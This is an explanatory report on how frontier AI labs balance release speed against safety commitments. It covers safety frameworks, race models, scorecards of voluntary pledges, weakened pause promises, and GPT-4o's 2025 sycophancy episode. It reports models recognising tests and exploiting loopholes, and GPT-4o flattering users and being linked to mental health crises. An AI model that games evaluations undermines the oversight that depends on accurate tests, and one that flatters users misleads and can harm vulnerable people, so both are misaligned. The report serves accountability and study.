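# How frontier AI companies balance speed with safety commitments, and what they tell investors, users and the public

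## What responsible development means at a frontier AI company

A frontier AI company, or "lab" for short, trains AI models that are among the most capable at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. They sell their models as chatbots, components of other firms' software, and agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Staying at the frontier is very expensive, and much of the money comes from investors who expect fast growth.

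The same companies tell the public that their technology could do serious harm. In its charter, OpenAI worries about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites that sentence alongside the labs' multi-billion-dollar valuations and rising pay offers, and doubts that good intentions will be enough. A lab has obligations to some people to move quickly and to others to be careful, and it can often meet both. They conflict when, say, a safety test needs three more weeks and a rival will launch in one.

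### Responsible innovation

The general idea of responsible development is older than the AI companies' policies. In *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten defined responsible innovation as taking care of the future through "collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present". They had publicly funded research in mind, and they divided the idea into four parts.

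Anticipation means asking early what a technology might do, including things nobody intends. At a lab this is mostly testing before release, in which staff and outside specialists try to get the model to help with a pathogen or a computer break-in. Reflexivity means that the people doing the work question their own aims and assumptions. The closest equivalent at a lab is internal review, in which a group that did not build the model reads the test results and can disagree with the people who did. Inclusion means involving the people the technology will affect, through surveys, panels or public consultation. Responsiveness means changing course based on what the other three reveal, which for a lab usually means holding back a release, limiting who gets it, or cancelling it.

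Internal review at a lab tends to focus on whether a model is safe enough to release, and much less on whether anyone should build it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes responsible development in terms closer to the labs' own. All three researchers worked at OpenAI at the time. They write that a responsible company tests for safety and security during development, studies the likely social impact before release, and is willing to delay or abandon a system. They consider a system responsibly developed if most people would tolerate its risks and accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. A lab could therefore release a safe model and still fail to meet the definition, if it didn't yet have grounds for thinking the model was safe. The definition does not include consulting the public.

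### Who can put pressure on a lab

Stakeholders are the people who affect a company's decisions or are affected by them. Each group has some influence over a lab, but each form of influence has a weakness.

| Who | What they can do | What weakens their hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | Refuse new money, sell shares, vote if their shares carry votes | They profit from speed too |
| Users and business customers | Cancel, or move to a rival | They can rarely judge how safe a model is |
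| Staff | Resign, warn the public, refuse a task | Those who leave lose their influence inside |
| Governments | Pass laws, fine, block a release, decline to buy | They know less than the company, which can relocate |
| People whom a model harms | Sue | Diffuse harm is hard to trace to one company, and a very large one may exceed what it can pay |
| The wider public | Vote, protest, boycott | Many of them were never customers |

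Most of the last column follows from points that Askell and colleagues make about markets, courts and regulators. The row for the wider public matters most to the discussion below. A car with bad brakes can kill its driver, but it can also kill a pedestrian who had no say in the purchase. Economists call this harm to outsiders a negative externality, and expect companies to spend too little on preventing it because it falls on someone else.

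### From test to release

The labs' main answer to these groups is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, an evaluation group, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had a framework by December 2025, according to its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most such commitments are voluntary, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law. Outsiders have also started to score companies on how well they keep their promises.

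A safety framework starts from a short list of catastrophic risks, usually biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Testers then try to get the most dangerous performance they can out of the model. OpenAI, for instance, tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best available software around it, because a determined attacker would end up with roughly the same thing. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

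Next, the company compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stated safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. At High, OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards before release. At Critical, it promises them during development too, and it is supposed to halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be sufficient. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra became the company's first model at the Critical level, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

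Most companies describe their thresholds in words, but Elon Musk's lab xAI uses numbers. It will deploy a model that answers fewer than 5% of restricted questions on biology and chemistry and has a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. Numerical thresholds are easier to check, but they aren't necessarily strict, since a model that was dishonest 49% of the time on MASK would meet the honesty threshold.

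If a model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse, monitor its output, restrict the riskiest functions to vetted users, and tighten security around the weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). At Google DeepMind, staff then write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve it before release.

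At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and recommends approval, further testing or stronger protections. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the equivalents at other companies. At Microsoft executive officers decide, at Amazon senior leadership does, and at Cohere the chief scientist does on the chief executive's behalf. Anthropic's 2025 policy, which it has since replaced, let the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" jointly approve stopgap safeguards. At the South Korean company Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. In most of these companies, the people who can overrule the safety reviewers are also responsible for revenue. That doesn't make them reckless,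 but the reviewers' independence depends more on custom than on power.

It can be hard for outsiders to know even who does the testing. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

These frameworks have two further limits. Bengio and colleagues report that the tests have become less reliable, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. The thresholds also cover only the dangers that a framework lists. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would deal with political manipulation outside its framework, through its terms of service and by monitoring use after release. A chatbot that flatters its users, or that lonely people come to depend on, could pass most of these frameworks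 without reaching a threshold.

The public learns about this work through the system card (some companies say model card), a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. For major releases, OpenAI has committed to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each category of danger, and its reasons for deploying the model. It has also committed to describe the safeguards for any model beyond the High threshold, though it reserves the right to redact what it publishes. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results by the day they deploy a new frontier model, and to state how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, with updates at least every six months for their most capable ones.

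The date of a card matters as much as its length, because a card published after launch can't help someone decide whether to adopt the model at launch. Release also happens in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has separate measures for research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment. A model can do damage in the first two stages, before customers know about it.

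A card is still the company's account of its own work, which is why there are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

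### Why competition pushes against caution

Caution is expensive and slows development. Testing takes staff, safeguards make products slower or more annoying to use, and some products that would be profitable are never released. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Competition can make these burdens harder to accept, because each week of delay may also give close rivals customers, data and talented staff.

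A simple two-player game shows how this can go wrong even if nobody wants it to. Two labs are close to finishing similar models, and each can either complete its safety work or race to release first. The payoffs are invented, and each pair lists Lab A's first.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Lab A is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Lab A races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If company B is careful, company A gets 6 by being careful and 8 by racing, since racing lets it launch first and take some of B's business. If B races, A gets 1 by being careful and 3 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had been careful.

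Askell and colleagues analyse games of this kind by asking how much each company trusts the other. Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability p. A's expected payoff is then 6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p from being careful and 8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p from racing. Racing is better by 2 at every value of p. With these numbers, A would race even if it were certain that B would be careful, so trust alone can't make A careful and the payoffs have to change.

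A shared rule can stop labs from racing. Suppose the law forbids release without certain safeguards, inspectors catch half of the labs that race, and a lab they catch loses 5 points through fines and a forced withdrawal. Labs that race then lose 2.5 points on average, so the payoffs for racing drop from 8 and 3 to 5.5 and 0.5, and care is the better choice in both columns. But if inspectors catch only one racer in five, the average loss is 1 point and both labs go on racing. For the rule to work, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed the 2 points a lab gains by racing.

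Verification can even work without a penalty, provided the labs meet repeatedly. Let them compete over ten releases, and let each be careful until it sees the other race, after which it races too. Two careful labs earn 60 points each. A lab that races from the start earns 8 per release until its rival notices and 3 per release from then on, so if the rival notices after two releases it ends with 40. It breaks even only if the rival takes six releases to notice. (The arrangement frays at the end. On a release that both labs expect to be the last, there is no later round in which to retaliate, and racing pays again. Askell and colleagues make a related point about very fast AI progress, which would make the contest more like a single round.)

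Some labs have written a version of this strategy into their policies as a competitor clause. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model of "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause protects the company from being stuck with the payoff of 1 in the table, and it might deter a rival from going first. But one careless lab can also free all the others from their promises, and a lab that misreads its rival may start racing for no reason.

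Experience in other industries suggests that checks on companies need the backing of someone with the power to enforce them. The American chemical industry set up Responsible Care to regulate itself, and the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Askell and colleagues report that the nuclear scheme has the better reputation, and suggest this may be because the scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose sanctions.

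Labs that want to make agreements with each other also face a legal problem. Felstead lists ways they could cooperate, including testing each other's models, sharing incident reports, and agreeing to pause development once a model crosses a threshold. The last is close to the pacing called for in 2026. But competitors who agree to hold back a product may be restricting output, which antitrust law is meant to prevent. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter labs from cooperating, even when the fear is unfounded.

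*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n labs, or "teams", where n can be more than two. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is their enmity towards rivals, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

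In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than losing, where e is the level of enmity. The reduction also adds a risk ε of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, which is one race in n when there are n teams. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), but if μ is at least en, teams choose full safety. With more teams, each one has less to lose by reducing safety, because it probably wasn't going to win. When μ is 2 and enmity is 1, the risk of disaster is zero with two teams and 60% with five. Halving the enmity reduces the risk with five teams to 20%.

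Surprisingly, more information can raise the risk in the model. With the same two teams, μ = 2 and full enmity, the risk rises from zero to one in three if each team learns its own capability. It rises to 42% if both teams learn each other's capability as well, because a leader who sees a rival just behind cuts safety to stay in front. This is partly an argument against openness. But the information in this model is about how capable the teams are, while the verification that helped in the two-lab game was about how careful they are. A system card contains both kinds of information, so publishing one could ease a race or intensify it.

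### The argument that safety sells

Both models assume that developers benefit from going first but not from being cautious. Either assumption could be wrong. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants often do better than pioneers, since they can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, and they say their own analysis examines the more pessimistic scenarios. They also doubt that the race has the kind of finish line that Armstrong and colleagues assume.

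Safety can also win customers. If buyers in the table's example notice which lab cut corners, and 3 points' worth of business moves from a lone racer to its careful rival, racing alone scores 5 instead of 8 and being careful alone scores 4 instead of 1. Each lab then does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, even without an inspector. The standard view in the economics of product safety is that people who prefer safe products, and can recognise them, pay more for them, and that companies planning to be around for decades protect their reputations. Drug companies also gain from being first, but they do not generally compete by lowering their safety standards.

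Buyers can't easily recognise which AI models are safe, much as a passenger can't inspect the software that flies the plane. Waiting to see which model fails is a poor way to find out if the failure might be irreversible. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation for drug safety is that regulation, liability and the market together have made unsafe products expensive for their makers, so safety sells there with a lot of help from the law. Demand for safety also depends on who would be harmed. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, but it has much less reason to pay extra for one that won't help a stranger build a weapon. Safety therefore probably sells best where the buyer would bear the harm, and worst for the catastrophic risks that most safety frameworks are about.

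Market pressure will reward some promises and punish others, and we have to study particular episodes to learn which. Four questions help in reading an episode. What exactly did the company promise, and what exceptions did it leave itself? What did it do when the promise conflicted with a deadline or a deal? Whom did it tell, and did they find out in time to act? How much time, computing power or business did the choice sacrifice, what harm did it cause, and who bore those losses? Companies rarely publish an answer to the last question, but it would help show how much they value safety, since a lab that cared only about speed would also keep every promise that required no sacrifice.

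## How far companies kept their promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Some companies made a second set of promises at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Researchers have since tried to score how well the companies kept these promises, but this has been hard, partly because the companies had rarely promised to disclose what they did to meet them.

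### What they promised, and what outsiders can check

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. The last column below is a rough judgement of what an outsider can see and does not come from the paper.

| Commitment | Questions | What an outsider can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
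| Have staff and outsiders attack the model to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 3 | Whatever test results the company publishes |
| Share information on risks with governments and other companies | 4 | Whether a forum exists, seldom what passes through it |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | Very little |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | Whether there is a reward scheme and whether it covers AI |
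| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | Whether the marks and detection tools work |
| Report on capabilities, limits and safety tests | 7 | The reports themselves |
| Research risks to society | 4 | Published research, but not how much power safety teams have |
| Work on society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 3 | Announced projects and courses |

Only the sixth commitment, on reporting, requires a company to publish anything. For the others, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to reveal, and it sometimes has a good reason to withhold information. For example, a detailed description of how a lab catches insiders stealing its model weights would help them avoid detection.

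The terms of the commitments were also loose. The first version covered only models more powerful than those already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could launch a slightly weaker model without the commitments applying to it. In September 2023 the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The White House set up no way to monitor the companies, and the commitments were to last only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

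According to the excerpts in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), signatories of the Seoul promises agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards, and to explain how they would stay below them. If they couldn't stay below them, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. They also agreed to tell the public how they were keeping these promises, as far as commercial secrecy allowed.

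Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework. The French company Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and still had no framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. The promise not to build a dangerous model is much harder to check. It applies only once a model crosses a threshold, and the company itself sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

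### The White House scores

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on all 30 questions. They read each company's blog posts, technical reports and policies up to the end of 2024, and used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for documents they had missed. They left out leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A company got 1 point if its own documents showed that it had done what the commitment describes, and 0 if they didn't.

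The researchers turned each of the eight commitments into yes-or-no questions, looked for documents on each question, and gave a 1 or a 0. For the seventh commitment, they asked whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 points out of 30. Apple scored lowest with 13%, or 4 points, and the average was 53%, or about 16 points.

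Each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. If OpenAI had published convincing evidence on three more questions, its score would have risen to 93.3% without any change in its practices.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. With three questions for each of 16 companies, that is about 8 of 48 possible points. Eleven companies scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together earned about 8 of their 15 possible points, so even they could document only about half of what they had promised.

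A zero here means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may be keeping a promise without disclosing it, for security or other reasons. They still think it fair to score disclosures, because the companies made the promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency.

Timing and the type of company explain some of the low scores. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the first signatories had signed seventeen months before it. Several signatories mostly don't develop models, so a promise to guard unreleased weights has little relevance to them. The choice of questions also affects the scores, because a company gets more than twice as much credit for full public reporting (seven questions) as for fully securing its weights (three). This weighting follows the wording of the commitments, but most people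 would weigh the two differently if a stolen model could help someone attack a power grid.

### The safety frameworks on paper

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies risk management, scored the safety frameworks that companies published after the 2024 Seoul summit. Its researchers assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They scored what each document commits the company to do, not whether the company does it. In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, which also used 65 criteria, a practice that a framework never mentioned scored 0% and an exemplary one scored 100%, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

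Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a hypothetical company would score if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best of all twelve combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
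| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance: who decides, who checks | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

One criterion is whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% on it, three companies scored 25% for mentioning a similar job, and the other eight scored 0%. The median is 0%, while the imaginary company gets Anthropic's 75%. Of the four parts, governance has the widest gap between the two, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may be because other industries worked out how to do it long ago. Appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, but seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

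The 46 points that the imaginary company misses are perhaps more worrying, because no lab has shown how to get them. Most frameworks had almost no process for finding dangers not already on the list. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and they tended to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. On the danger of people losing control of an AI system, companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

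Frameworks also tend to be vague about the most important decisions, such as whether to pause development. Most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for these decisions, and it often isn't clear who has the final say. Such wording makes it hard to show that a company has broken a promise.

The researchers concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and nuclear power is a demanding standard for it. The 34% score is therefore better evidence of how much freedom the frameworks leave the companies than of failure. The researchers conclude that the frameworks currently work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold a company to account.

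### The pledges that companies weakened

SaferAI's researchers had already noticed that some companies softened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without a clear justification. News outlets reported the charge in July 2026, in stories such as WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). They were covering the *AI Safety Index*, a study published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

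The institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in areas such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how to weigh the evidence. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

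Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Small differences between these grades don't mean much. For example, OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C because it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3.

The finding about weakened pledges doesn't depend on the grades. The reviewers wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped a promise to pause if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic replaced its 2023 promise to pause with one that depends on its rivals. An early version of Google DeepMind's framework said the company "would put on hold further deployment" then, and one reviewer judged that later versions had in effect voided that promise.

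OpenAI's change is harder to judge. An early version of its framework let the company deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The 2025 rule for High models is fairly close to that, since both allow the company to deploy a dangerous model if the safeguards are good enough, so part of the change may only be in how risk is classified. The competitor clause loosens the promise more clearly. Still, OpenAI can use it to relax its requirements only if it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

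Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who served on the panel, made a stronger charge in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. He said companies now plan to release systems even when it is "demonstrably unsafe to do so". The frameworks allow something like that under certain conditions, which falls short of a plan to do it.

The same companies also expanded their frameworks to cover more dangers and procedures, even as their promises to stop became weaker. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Meta's now covers loss of control, and Anthropic promised a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures.

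Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quoted a reply from only one company, Mistral. It said the study penalises companies that publish their model weights, since their customers can build in the safety controls they need. It also said open models are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. This argument has some merit on the question of who should control safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no framework two years after the Seoul summit. A company that publishes its weights can still write one, as Meta did.

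Axios also pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Two of the headings cover whether a company endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is broad agreement that it can be built safely, and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could reasonably decline both, so the grades partly measure agreement with the institute.

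### A good score and good conduct

All three studies rely mostly on what companies publish, so they can underrate a careful lab that discloses little and overrate one that makes false claims. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

A company's written commitments can also look better than its conduct. Meta's whistleblower protection policy earned reasonable marks, but the reviewers found that Meta was enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. xAI's framework sets numerical thresholds but also allows for the benefits of releasing a model to outweigh the risks found in testing. Google was one of the six highest-scoring companies in the White House study, each with at least 60%, but a few months after the study's cut-off it released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the model's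 safety report.

Scoring can even penalise companies for being candid. OpenAI was the only company to say how its outside testing relates to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had used the model broadly for a period. The reviewers criticised the delay, but rivals that disclosed nothing may have the same delay or a longer one. The law could create a similar incentive. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates the framework it wrote for itself, so a company's lawyers might well make the framework harder to violate.

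The studies also measure different things, so OpenAI's 83.3% and Anthropic's 34% can't be compared. OpenAI's figure is the share of promised actions that a company could document, while Anthropic's measures the strength of the promises. A company that promised very little could score well on the first measure and very badly on the second. The three studies also aren't fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence when it assembled the material on safety frameworks, though its own reviewers did the grading.

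The best-supported conclusion is that leading companies weakened their promises to stop. For several of them, anyone can check this by comparing the old and new wording, without having to trust the institute. It is also fairly safe to say that the largest labs can document most of what they promised the White House, and the average signatory about half. The effect of the promises on behaviour is much less certain. The six best-performing companies in the White House study were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and they may have been doing much of this work anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report, six months after making such commitments, what they did about each one and whether they would have done it regardless, which the White House did not ask for in 2023.

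## GPT-4o and its users, from hurried testing to retirement

OpenAI scored highest of the signatories on the White House commitments, but that score was based on its own documents. The history of GPT-4o gives a better idea of how the company weighed its tests against launch dates and user numbers. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and became the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI accidentally made it much more flattering in April 2025, replaced it that August, brought it back after protests, and retired it in February 2026.

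### A week of testing before the launch

In a July 2024 Washington Post report, republished by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with GPT-4o's launch said that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to speed through the tests for catastrophic dangers because the company's leaders had already set a launch date in May. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. GPT-4o was the first big release to go through the company's new preparedness tests, and staff fitted them into a single week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

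OpenAI didn't dispute that the testing took a week. A member of its preparedness team told the Post that the time was "squeezed" but sufficient to complete the tests, and that afterwards the team had said "Let's not do it again". Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that the company "didn't cut corners", that it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and that it would allow more time in future.

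The team had expected this problem. In April it agreed with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI would fall back on an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming. It also did practice runs and had evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The early party invitation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since OpenAI would have had a version to launch whatever the tests found. The bigger weakness was the limited time to analyse the results, which the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group about. The fallback plan could help only if someone had time to recognise a result as alarming.

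Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass the preparedness tests. These tests covered only catastrophic risks, so more time for them probably wouldn't have revealed the harms that people later blamed on the model.

### How user ratings produced a flatterer

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. It makes such updates partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, among other things, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

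The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

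Invented numbers can show how this happens. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 7 points and a flattering one 5, while users give the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 8. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, 6.4 to 5.6. If they make up two fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.2 to 5.8. Two changes that each add a fifth would look harmless if engineers tested them separately, but together they would make the model flatter users. OpenAI's early assessment was similarly that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have tipped the model toward flattery.

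The update then went through the usual checks. Automated tests of maths, coding and chat generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered answers on subjects such as suicide and health. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic, a rival, had developed a test for it in 2022. The small share of users who received the new version in a trial seemed to like it.

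Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees told them that users in the trial were also more likely to return daily to this version, which staff called HH. How often users returned had by then become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

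Experienced staff also chat with each new version before launch, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some felt HH was slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

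OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later said that this was "the wrong call". A company would understandably hesitate to hold back an update because a few people thought it felt wrong, but the trial was a poor way to settle this disagreement. The team worried that the model was too eager to please, and a model with that fault is likely to get good ratings from users.

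The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The worst version was in general use for only a few days, but a milder one remained the default.

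### What the two post-mortems promised

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let more people test updates before release, and give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found the explanation "relatively thin" and was delighted with the detailed account that followed on 2 May.

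In its second post-mortem, OpenAI made a more demanding promise. It would treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence against the model was a tester's judgement. It would also add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had said very little in advance about the April update because it expected users to notice only a small change.

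Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to announce updates, but its promise to block bad launches is much harder to check. They may never hear about an update that OpenAI holds back, so they would mostly learn about the bad ones it failed to block.

### From a small percentage to a number of people

OpenAI had some evidence about emotional dependence before the April update. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users, and asked 981 people to use it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. But it suggests that a high rate of return, which counted in HH's favour, is weak evidence that users are doing well.

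In March 2025 Altman and other leaders began receiving emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time OpenAI searched conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries eventually found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

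Press investigations can't show how common such cases are. The best source for this is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates how many weekly users showed signs of distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so a share of 0.07% is about 560,000 people. The last column below compares the October version of GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, with GPT-4o on difficult conversations of each kind.

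| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Drop in undesired answers from GPT-4o to GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

Adding up the third column would count some people more than once, since the same person can show several signs. The number of distinct people would be 1.2 million if the groups overlapped completely and about 3 million if they didn't overlap at all.

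The estimates could also be far off, because rare events are hard to measure. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be false. OpenAI acknowledges it has to accept some false alarms and says its estimates may change materially.

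Many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT. The estimates also date from after GPT-5 became the default, so they don't measure the harm that GPT-4o did. But they show how many people a small change in a chatbot's behaviour could affect. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. Most people prone to it would show no sign of it in a given week.

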